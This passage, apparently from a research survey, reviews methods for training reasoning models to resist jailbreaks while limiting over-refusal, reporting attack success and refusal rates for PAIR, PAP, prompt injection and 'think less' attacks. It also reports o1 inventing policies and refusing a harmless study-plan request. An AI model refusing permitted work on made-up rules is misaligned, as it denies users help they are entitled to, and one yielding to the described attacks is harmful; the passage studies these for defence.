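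Drafting an answer seems to add a little protection beyond reasoning about policy. The researchers used the same 80,000 requests to build their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about policy without drafting an answer. The transferred PAIR prompts succeeded against this version 15% of the time and PAP prompts 4%, compared with 10% and 3% against Answer-Then-Check. Most of the fall from 65% for PAIR and 35% for PAP therefore didn't depend on the draft.

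The hidden draft is itself a risk, because the training teaches a model to outline harmful answers. Cao and colleagues scored the drafts for harm from 0 (harmless) to 1, and the average was 0.21 overall and 0.38 for openly harmful requests. A company can remove the draft before the user sees it, but anyone who runs an openly published model can read it. Keeping the draft short limits how much it reveals. A version with added reinforcement learning brought the average harm score below 0.01, which suggests that a model can check its intended answer without writing out anything dangerous.

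The check itself sometimes fails. On the transferred PAIR prompts, the model wrote a harmful draft and judged it safe in 8% of cases, close to the overall failure rate of 10%. Most of the remaining failures on that attack were therefore probably errors of judgement rather than correct verdicts that the model ignored. This problem differs from the recognition gap, and more pressure to follow the verdict wouldn't solve it.

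### Reflection as a way to refuse less

Safety reasoning can also help a model recognize that a request is harmless. *Think Before Refusal* (Si and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce false refusals through reflection. Results from Answer-Then-Check suggest that training can reduce both successful attacks and false refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 6.4% to 2.8% on XSTest's safe prompts and from 15.0% to 11.3% on OKTest. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on both tests.

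Cao and colleagues also tested the models on harmless requests with the same kinds of disguise as harmful ones, which the prompting studies had not done. Llama refused 0.8% of them both before and after training, while Qwen's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 1.6%. A model that had only learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak would have refused far more. This is some of the best evidence that training on safety reasoning can improve a model's judgement, at least for requests similar to those in its training data.

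A bare refusal may harm someone who asks about self-harm, so the researchers added 524 examples of supportive answers for these cases. Two models used as judges rated the trained models' responses above plain refusals in 88% to 95% of comparisons.

It is less clear that the reflection caused the lower refusal rates. The comparison model, trained on WildJailbreak without reflection, refused 5.2% of XSTest prompts, which was also slightly fewer than the original Llama. The number of examples mattered too. With only 500 examples, average attack success on Qwen was 11%, not far above the 6% for the full dataset on the same tests. But the model refused about 9% of harmless requests, compared with 7% before training and 6% with the full dataset. A few hundred examples seem to be enough to teach a model to refuse jailbreaks, but not to teach it which requests it can answer.

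### Which ingredients matter

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) compared training sets under the same conditions in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which appeared at ACL 2026. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected different kinds of reasoning about the resulting prompts. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to these prompts and 100 harmless XSTest questions. They trained four reasoning models on each set and tested them with plain harmful questions and two jailbreak methods, PAP and PAIR.

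The simplest method was to train on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the jailbreaks, keeping only those that a classifier judged safe. This reduced PAIR's average success rate only from 76% to 63%.

The researchers traced much of the failure to a pattern they call weak vacillation. In its reasoning, the model refuses the core of a request but considers going along with the framing, for example by writing the scene in the requested detective style without the bomb-making steps. The classifier doesn't flag such reasoning because it contains nothing harmful. Filtering doubled the share of weak vacillation in the data, from 33% to 66%. In a test with 250 examples per set, removing every other risky pattern didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

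Only 6.6% of the distilled responses had none of the risky patterns, so the researchers changed the instructions that DeepSeek-R1 follows when writing them. It must now assess the risk first and, if the request breaks a rule, refuse at once without looking for another way to fulfil it. The table compares the results of training on this "strict" reasoning with those of other training sets, averaged across the four models. The reasoning score combines two mathematics tests and one programming test.

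| Training set | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| Plain DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| Strict reasoning | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| Checklist of harm categories | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Refusals without reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

Long reasoning wasn't necessary. The short examples, written by GPT-4o, were about 40% as long as the strict ones and worked almost as well. The checklist gives a yes or no for each of eight kinds of harm taken from Safety Chain-of-Thought, an earlier method by Yang and colleagues. Training on it gave the lowest attack success and the highest over-refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that the longer reasoning added alternative interpretations, such as a curious user, that rarely changed the verdict. This is unsurprising for harmful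 questions, but for an ambiguous request the alternative interpretation may be the right one, and the study's jailbreak tests contained no ambiguous requests.

Some reasoning did seem necessary. Training on refusals without reasoning, which is close to the comparison that Reasoning-to-Defend lacked, was far less effective on average. But its effect varied widely between models. It left attack success unchanged at 63.3% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Qwen3-14B, it gave the lowest attack success rate of any training set, 1.3%, but the model's programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9.

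Even this comparison is imperfect, because every refusal in the set was the same sentence after an empty chain of thought. These models normally reason at length, so the training also taught them to skip this reasoning when they detected harm. When a model missed the harm, it could reason as usual and comply. A fairer test would keep varied, specific refusals and remove only the reasoning, or use models that don't normally write out their reasoning.

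Training on the 100 harmless questions reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal from as much as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, but raised attack success from 1.3%–2.0% to 4.0%–7.3%. The 6.7% to 12.0% range probably underestimates over-refusal on harmless requests in general, because both the training questions and the 150 test questions came from XSTest.

The same problem affects the study's comparison with STAR-1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 refused 34.0% of the XSTest questions, while the strict-reasoning model refused 6.7%, but the strict-reasoning model had been trained on questions from the same collection. Miao and colleagues measured only 2.4% to 7.6% over-refusal after STAR-1 training, on four other models and with a different judge, so a dataset's effect on over-refusal may depend heavily on the model being trained.

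### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues reported that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, which had little resistance to harmful requests, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version used SafeChain examples with long reasoning, and another, DirectRefusal, used a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

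| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain examples | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable. This contradicted the SafeChain team's earlier report that their data improved safety and raised some reasoning scores.

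Huang and colleagues' results on other models fit a fixed trade-off less well. After training on the SafeChain examples, the model LIMO lost eight points on a science test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the same test, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model's loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning.

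Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the target model, s1.1-7B, rephrase the training examples and kept the other settings the same. The model's reasoning score before safety training was 57.8.

| Training examples | Reasoning score with original wording | Reasoning score with the model's own wording |
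|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT (structured harm assessment) | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Average safety on three sets of harmful prompts stayed above 96% in every case. Rewording therefore recovered much of the loss on two datasets with little reduction in safety. All three models still remained 9 to 16 points below the original. The poor result for R1-ACT shows that including safety reasoning in the examples doesn't by itself protect a model's other abilities.

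Other studies found much smaller losses. In the ACL study, the four training sets in the table above that include reasoning lowered the average reasoning score by 0.7 to 2.1 points. A fifth set, written with instructions from an earlier method called RealSafe, raised it by 0.3 points. Across all five sets, the largest loss on a single model was 5.3 points, for strict reasoning on the Llama model. Answer-Then-Check lowered the average score across mathematics, programming and general knowledge by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. Safe Trigger lowered scores by 0.2 points when converted to the same 100-point scale. Its tests included no advanced mathematics or programming, where losses have been largest, so its result is weaker evidence that losses are small.

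The training settings are a likely reason for the difference. Both safety-tax studies made five passes through the data and used a learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.00005. Zhang, Loye and colleagues got their best results at a tenth of that rate, and found that higher rates harmed both reasoning and safety. They also included harmless examples with full reasoning, while Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests. SafeChain used a fifth of Huang and colleagues' learning rate, two passes instead of five, and a dataset in which more than half of the requests were harmless.

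Training on examples that skip the reasoning can be especially damaging. In the ACL study, refusals that followed an empty chain of thought lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 92.2 to 52.2, even at the lower learning rate. DirectRefusal's short, fixed thoughts may cause similar damage by teaching the model that it can answer without reasoning. That would explain why Huang and colleagues found a much smaller loss with SafeChain's longer reasoning at the same settings.

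Researchers still disagree about whether the tax is inherent. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, define it as an inevitable loss of general performance, and note that even methods designed to reduce it leave a slight loss. The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves the question to measurement. If J is a model's reasoning score, the change is

Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before)

and there is a tax only if Δ is negative. By this definition the tax is real in most of the studies above, but its size varies from a fraction of a point to nearly 40 points, so it can't be a fixed price for safety. The smaller losses are also hard to measure precisely. One of the mathematics tests in the ACL study has only 30 problems, which the researchers ran four times.

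Doing the safety training first could avoid the tax, because later reasoning training could repair any loss of reasoning ability. But that later training may weaken safety unless it also includes examples of safety reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training had raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which evaluated 32 open models, also warns that later training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

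## Training that rewards safe and helpful answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning leads to a good answer. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts by their results. How much protection this adds varies widely between studies. On one small model, it cut the average success rate of the jailbreak types in its training data from 81% to 0%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 6%. On another, the automated attack PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before training and 76% afterwards.

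### Why a reward for safety isn't enough

In a hypothetical example, a model receives requests that all sound alarming, although 70% are harmless. One grader scores only safety, giving 1 point for any safe reply and −3 for a harmful one. A second grader also scores helpfulness, so it gives no points for refusing a harmless request.

| Request | Response | Safety only | Safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
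| Harmless | Helps | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Helps | −3 | −3 |

The next table gives the average score for three ways of responding. In the last row, the model reasons about each request and correctly classifies 90% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones.

| Way of responding | Safety only | Safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1.00 | 0.30 |
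| Help with everything | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reason, then help or refuse | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A model graded only on safety can get the top score by refusing every request, because a refusal is never unsafe, so reasoning can't improve its score any further. When the grader also rewards helpfulness, refusing everything scores much worse than distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training then favours any reasoning that helps the model make this distinction, even if the grader scores only the final answer.

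The larger the penalty for a harmful answer, the more cautious the best policy is. If a harmful answer scores −3, helping has a higher expected score than refusing only when the request is more than 80% likely to be harmless. If a harmful answer scored 0 instead, the threshold would be 50%. Two developers whose models recognize harmful requests equally well could therefore have very different rates of over-refusal if they set different penalties.

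Several of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each prompt several times and training compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a harmful prompt. Six are refusals, which score 1, and two are harmful answers, which score −3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so each refusal has an advantage of 0.58 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the refusals more probable and the harmful answers less probable. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Most methods also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. This limits the damage that a narrow reward can do to the model's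 other behaviour.

### Deliberative alignment step by step

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train its o-series reasoning models. The method has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give this model a set of requests, with the safety rules that apply to each one in the prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
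3. Remove the rules from the examples, and use a grader that can see them to discard poor examples.
4. Fine-tune the model on the examples that remain.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can see the rules scores the model's new attempts.

Removing the rules from the prompt forces the model to learn them. It could previously look up the relevant passage, but after step 3 it has to produce the same reasoning from the request alone, so it no longer needs a long policy document in every conversation. OpenAI contrasts this with earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which used written principles to label training answers but didn't teach the model the text of those principles.

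People don't have to write the reasoning or the answers, so extending the method to new rules takes little work. The company removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined its safety reasoning.

Relying on models is also a weakness. The LessWrong commentary *on deliberative alignment* argues that using a model to judge outputs during its own training could entrench any mistake present at the start. OpenAI checks the finished model against human evaluations, but according to the commentary, these will probably catch roughly the same problems as existing methods.

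### What OpenAI's first results showed

In December 2024, OpenAI compared its o1 models with GPT-4o, an earlier model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. An automated grader judged the answers against OpenAI's own policy.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the harder set of harmful requests | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Safe answers in toxic conversations from WildChat | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
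| XSTest's harmless prompts answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |

OpenAI also reported that resistance to jailbreaks improved greatly, especially on StrongREJECT, which it scored with the strict goodness@0.1 measure. It said o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts.

o1 did much better than GPT-4o on harmful requests but only slightly better on harmless text. Its refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts corresponds to 15 refusals, compared with 19 for GPT-4o and 6 for o1-preview. The gain was much larger for harmless requests with images, of which o1 answered 96% and GPT-4o 48%. However, the share of safe answers to harmful image requests fell from 99% with GPT-4o to 96% with o1.

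These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. The companies' models differed in size, training data, general reasoning ability and safety policy. A model from Anthropic or Google could also lose points for following its own developer's rules where they differ from OpenAI's. Even o1 and GPT-4o differed in far more than their safety training. To isolate the method's effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same reasoning model on the same requests, one with the safety rules in its reasoning and one without. According to the commentary on LessWrong, attackers had also designed the jailbreaks for models that didn't reason about rules, so o1 hadn't yet been tested against attacks aimed at its chain of thought.

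Training a model to reason about rules can also lead it to invent new ones. OpenAI used GPT-4o to search more than 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought for signs of deception. In 91 cases (0.09%), the model made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user asked o1 for a study plan to support a university application. The model reasoned that universities warn against using AI to cheat, compared its help to "doping" and refused. The search was for deception, so it wouldn't have found every refusal of this kind.

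### The recipe on smaller models

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tests the method outside OpenAI. The researchers had several reasoning models write safety reasoning, then used it to train six ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. A larger or safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student. However, the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, lost 48% to 57% of its score on ordinary tests after learning from a weak teacher, a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

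The trained students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on the first try drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers tended to resemble the original model more closely than the safe ones did, in both word probabilities and internal activity. The researchers infer that the students kept some of the original model's unsafe behaviour even after learning a new style of reasoning.

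To test this, they generated eight answers and chose the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. Even after reinforcement learning, this reduced attack success by an average of 21.9% to 48.0%, depending on the benchmark. In the version tested after fine-tuning alone, the method lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. It also requires generating eight answers instead of one.

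### Detailed rules or worked cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (ACL 2026) question whether models should be taught detailed rules. They give the example of an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website hosted for the class. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would forbid a model from assisting, while a worked case could show why the setting matters. They compare detailed rules with a combination of worked cases and a brief instruction to respect social norms and the law.

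The instructions were first put in the prompt, without any training. Llama-3 is an ordinary chat model, and Deepthought is a small reasoning model. PAP is an attack that uses persuasion.

| Model | Attack | No instructions | Detailed rules | Brief rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama-3-70B | PAIR | 34% | 59% | 55% |
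| Llama-3-70B | PAP | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 49% | 27% | 20% |

Detailed rules made the reasoning model safer but made the Llama models much easier to jailbreak. They also reduced all three models' helpfulness on XSTest. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules makes a model concentrate on the listed dangers and miss others. This may explain why cases did better than rules, but it can't explain most of the Llama models' loss of safety, because cases raised PAIR's success almost as much. Perhaps the instruction to reason at length made the Llama models easier to jailbreak because they weren't trained to reason that way.

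The training experiments used only 500 harmful requests. CADA, the paper's own method, adds reinforcement learning to reasoning based on cases. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT's requests.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
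| Fine-tuning on reasoning from rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning from cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

CADA beat both kinds of fine-tuning on reasoning, and over-refusal fell slightly. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 12.0% to 10.9%, and Deepthought's fell from 11.2% to 8.8%. Fine-tuning on cases alone instead raised the rates to 14.8% and 13.4%. Scores in mathematics, logic and general knowledge barely changed, though Llama's general-knowledge score started at only 34%. Guessing on this four-option test would give 25%, so there was little room to detect a loss.

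Training on refusals without reasoning protected Deepthought against jailbreaks far better than CADA did. But Jin and colleagues report that it also made the models much less helpful, which suggests that the main benefit of reasoning for Deepthought was to limit over-refusal. On Llama, however, CADA also had the lowest attack success rate. Many studies of safety reasoning omit the comparison with training on refusals alone.

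CADA gives the model a reward of −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal with reasoning. The training set has no harmless requests, so a model that reasoned briefly and then refused everything would get a perfect score. The researchers credit the KL penalty and the reward for reasoning with preventing this. The small amount of training may also have helped, in which case longer training could bring over-refusal back. A refusal with reasoning scores 1 whether the reasoning is good or bad, because the researchers found that models that explained a refusal usually explained it sensibly.

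Another version used preference optimisation, with the reasoned answer as the better choice and a bare refusal as the worse one. It lowered over-refusal almost as much as CADA did, to 11.2% on Llama and 9.2% on Deepthought, but stopped fewer attacks. PAIR attacks still succeeded 37.8% of the time on Llama and 81.1% on Deepthought.

### Whether the two findings conflict

OpenAI found that teaching a model detailed rules made it safer and more helpful, while Jin and colleagues found that detailed rules did not reliably improve safety and consistently lowered helpfulness. The results are compatible because the experiments had little in common beyond having models reason from rules.

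Part of the evidence against rules comes from putting them in the prompt, which deliberative alignment doesn't do when the model is in use. The training experiments copied deliberative alignment's fine-tuning but not its reinforcement learning. They also started from models with 8 billion parameters, one of which had no training in long reasoning. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) points out that OpenAI's method assumes a model that can already reason at length. A model that can't may do better imitating an example than interpreting a policy.

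The study also doesn't test whether CADA would beat rules under equal conditions, because CADA received reinforcement learning and the rule-based version didn't. In the fairest comparison, between the two fine-tuned versions, the case-based one did better on both models and against both attacks, though the margin was only 1 to 9 percentage points. These results are useful evidence for developers of small open models who have only a few hundred examples, but much less so for a company that can train a strong reasoning model on a large set of examples and then grade its answers against the rules.

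### Using judgement the model already has

If models often recognise the harm they assist with, training could try to make them use this recognition when they answer. Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, started with unaligned base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to refuse requests. They found that guiding these models to reason about safety, including by reflecting explicitly on their own thinking, defended effectively against jailbreaks while preserving the quality of their answers.

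Starting with a base model is informative because it has no trained refusals for the instructions to trigger. If guidance alone makes it resist jailbreaks, much of the necessary knowledge must come from ordinary text. Similarly, Song and colleagues used probes and found signs of harm recognition even in models without working refusals.

Mou and colleagues then developed a training method, SaRO, to make this reflection routine. Its first stage teaches the model to reason in a reflective style, and its second encourages it to find and correct mistakes in that reasoning. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than earlier reasoning-based methods. *Beyond SFT* (2025) classes SaRO as offline training, which uses responses collected in advance. CADA generates new responses as the model changes, so it can respond to mistakes that appear only during training.

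SDGO rewards a model for acting on its own judgement. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, had the same model answer a request, judge whether the request was harmful and judge whether the answer was. The judgements determined the base reward:

| Judgement of the request | Judgement of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
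| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also rates whether each answer is appropriate to the request. If an answer is safe but inappropriate, its reward changes sign, so refusing a request that the model classifies as safe should score −0.5 instead of 0.5. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, and some of each were written in the disguises used by four kinds of jailbreak. Training ran for three rounds, and after every 2,000 examples the model generated new answers for the next round.

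The results below compare each model before and after training. The unfamiliar requests come from MaliciousInstruct, a separate collection, and the training data didn't include PAIR.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the four training attacks | 34% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Average attack success on unfamiliar requests | 28% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
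| PAIR on unfamiliar requests | 6% | 0% | 32% | 4% |
| XSTest's safe prompts refused | 6% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Mathematics score | 88% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

The 0% rates are for attacks used in training, so they are weaker evidence of general protection, but the fall in PAIR's success on Qwen shows that some of the protection carried over to a new attack. Over-refusal rose modestly, by four percentage points on both models, though this tripled the rate on Qwen. Ding and colleagues conclude that SDGO doesn't make the models overly defensive, and it did cause less over-refusal than fine-tuning on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the rates to 12% and 17%. Fine-tuning also left attack success slightly higher, at 4% and 6% on the training attacks. These results favour reinforcement learning over imitation, although the two methods also used different answers for training.

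Before training, Qwen recognised the harm but helped anyway in 62% of tests with the attacks used in training. After training, this recognition gap fell to zero. A model that called every request harmful and refused would also have no gap, so the measure is only meaningful alongside tests of helpfulness. ICD, a defensive prompt containing examples of safe behaviour, brought Llama's gap to zero but cut its mathematics score from 88% to 33%.

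SDGO also depends on the model judging safety correctly. If the model mistakes a harmful request and its harmful answer for safe ones, the answer can receive a reward of 0.5, while a correct refusal could be judged inappropriate and receive −0.5. SDGO trains the model to use its existing ability to recognise harm, so any improvement in that ability has to come from elsewhere. The reward for refusing a request labelled harmful is also twice the reward for helping with one labelled safe. Since the same weights produce the labels and the answers, training might make the model more likely to treat requests in general as harmful, which could account for some of the added over-refusal.

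Ding and colleagues tested the connection between judging and answering by fine-tuning both the original Qwen model and the SDGO model to judge more than 2,500 harmful prompts. Attack success on unfamiliar requests then fell from 3% to 0% for the SDGO model and from 51% to 46% for the original. They take this as a sign that better judgement leads to safer answers after SDGO training. The test can't show much because the SDGO model's rate could fall by only three points. Also, every added prompt was harmful, so the model may have become quicker to judge any request as harmful.

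After training, the model can answer without first writing out a judgement. SDGO is therefore evidence that recognition can improve a model's safety even if the model produces no readable reasoning when it answers.

### Reasoning that only confirms a verdict

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, attribute much of the remaining over-refusal to what they call "rubber stamp" reasoning, which only confirms an answer the model has already settled on. If a model decides to refuse as soon as a prompt looks dangerous, its reasoning can't correct the mistake when an honest user's question only sounds alarming.

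Kim and Kumar tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and scored the reasoning and the answers with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content. Most of the reasoning was harmless throughout. When it became harmful, the answers tended to become more harmful too. They conclude that the models either avoid dangerous possibilities or follow them without recovering.

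This is weak evidence that the model reached its verdict before reasoning. The classifier measures whether text is harmful, and a model could carefully compare innocent and criminal explanations for a request without writing anything harmful. The prompts were also all harmful, so refusing quickly may have been right. To show that the verdict came first, researchers would need to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

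Their remedy builds on TARS, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues that scores harmful prompts for safety and harmless ones for helpfulness. TARS gives the reasoning and the answer a single shared score. The new method, SEAR, scores them separately on harmful prompts and in opposite directions:

reasoning reward = min(harm in reasoning, 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − harm in answer

The model earns points for exploring how it might comply, then for giving a safe answer anyway. Making the reasoning more harmful than the cap of 0.3 earns no extra points. In a published example, the model begins to work through a request to blackmail someone, then stops and refuses. Kim and Kumar compare this with mathematics, where a model can try a wrong approach, notice the mistake and recover.

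Adding the two rewards into one score made the reasoning far more harmful than necessary, including on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. When the researchers stopped training on attempts whose answers were already as safe as possible, the reasoning became less harmful, contrary to the aim. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text solved both problems.

They combined safety against two attacks, PAIR and GCG, with the share of harmless prompts answered on XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject:

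combined score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A version rewarded only for its answers, which reproduces the TARS approach, scored 0.892, and the much larger TARS-7B scored 0.909. Kim and Kumar also report that SEAR over-refuses less than TARS-7B. But the combined score is a poor measure of balance, because squaring the two scores favours uneven results. A model that refused everything could score 1 for safety and 0 for compliance, giving 0.71, slightly better than a model with 0.70 on both.

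SEAR also did well when an attacker replaced the beginning of its reasoning with harmful text. On ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for a version rewarded only for its answers and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary reasoning model of similar size. Kim and Kumar take this as evidence that SEAR has learned to recover from dangerous reasoning. However, the version rewarded only for its answers had most of the same advantage over Qwen3-1.7B without the reward for harmful reasoning.

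The model might also resist this attack because its answers don't depend on its reasoning, which is close to the rubber stamp that SEAR was meant to remove. Publishing such a model openly would also expose its harmful reasoning, the same risk as with Answer-Then-Check's hidden drafts.

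## Changing the reasoning while keeping the model fixed

Training a model to reason about safety changes its weights, which makes it hard to tell whether safer answers come from the reasoning or from a greater readiness to refuse. A cleaner experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes only the reasoning, by letting the model reason for longer, stopping it from reasoning at all, or inserting a sentence into its chain of thought. This design comes closest to showing that reasoning itself makes a model safer, because if attacks succeed less often, the cause must lie in what happened while the model was answering.

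This test is imperfect. An inserted sentence about safety is also an instruction, much like a reminder in the prompt. Some methods also add a classifier, or generate several continuations and keep the most promising one. Either step could lower attack success even if the reasoning had no effect.

### More reasoning for OpenAI's o1 models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning uses more inference-time compute, which is the computing a model does to produce an answer. The researchers requested more reasoning without training the models to resist adversarial attacks or telling them what attacks to expect.

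Most experiments used a stand-in for a jailbreak. The prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the passage with examples of problems "solved" the attacker's way. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when a web page contained hidden instructions to print the word "COMPROMISED".

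Ignoring a planted wrong answer is much simpler than deciding whether to help someone who may be dangerous. Two other experiments are closer to real jailbreaks. In one, Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, and the strict goodness@0.1 score rose almost steadily with more reasoning. In the other, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They stopped after finding 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

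| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning doubled the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which is useful but far from preventing jailbreaks entirely. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompts tested at the lowest reasoning level had all worked against more reasoning, while those tested at the highest level had all worked against less.

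### Where more reasoning didn't help

The most important exception was an attack using ambiguous requests, in which an attacking model received a forbidden topic and could write any prompt that might draw out relevant information. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. In one example, it turned a request about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a general question about online privacy technologies. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the grader, which compared the answer with the original topic even though answering the rewritten question may not have broken OpenAI's rules.

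That defence is reasonable, but it also means that longer reasoning can't help a model detect bad intent once the attacker has removed every sign of it from the prompt. Refusing such questions anyway would mostly affect people who care about their privacy.

In another exception, a small increase in reasoning sometimes made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. A "think less" attack also got the model to cut its reasoning short, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers could at least watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

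The researchers also found that, at a given requested level of reasoning (except the lowest), attacks succeeded more often when the chain of thought was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. They call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets trapped in unproductive loops. The most confusing prompts may also cause both long reasoning and failure. Either way, asking for more reasoning can help on average even though the longest individual chains of thought are less safe.

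The experiment tested the effect of more reasoning in general, which in o1 is hard to separate from the effect of more reasoning about safety. OpenAI trains its o-series models to consider its rules, and in one published chain of thought from the arithmetic experiment, the model begins by planning a "policy-compliant, correct, helpful answer". A model without this habit might spend the extra time planning how to comply with the request. The tasks included no harmless requests that sound alarming, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

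### Removing the reasoning from open models

A month later, *SafeChain* reported a seemingly opposite result. It tested DeepSeek's R1 models, which have from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, with their normal reasoning and with three alternatives. ZeroThink gives the model an empty chain of thought, so it must answer immediately. LessThink starts the reasoning with a short statement that the model can answer without thinking much. MoreThink keeps the model reasoning by deleting its attempts to stop, up to ten times or until it has written 10,000 tokens (small pieces of text).

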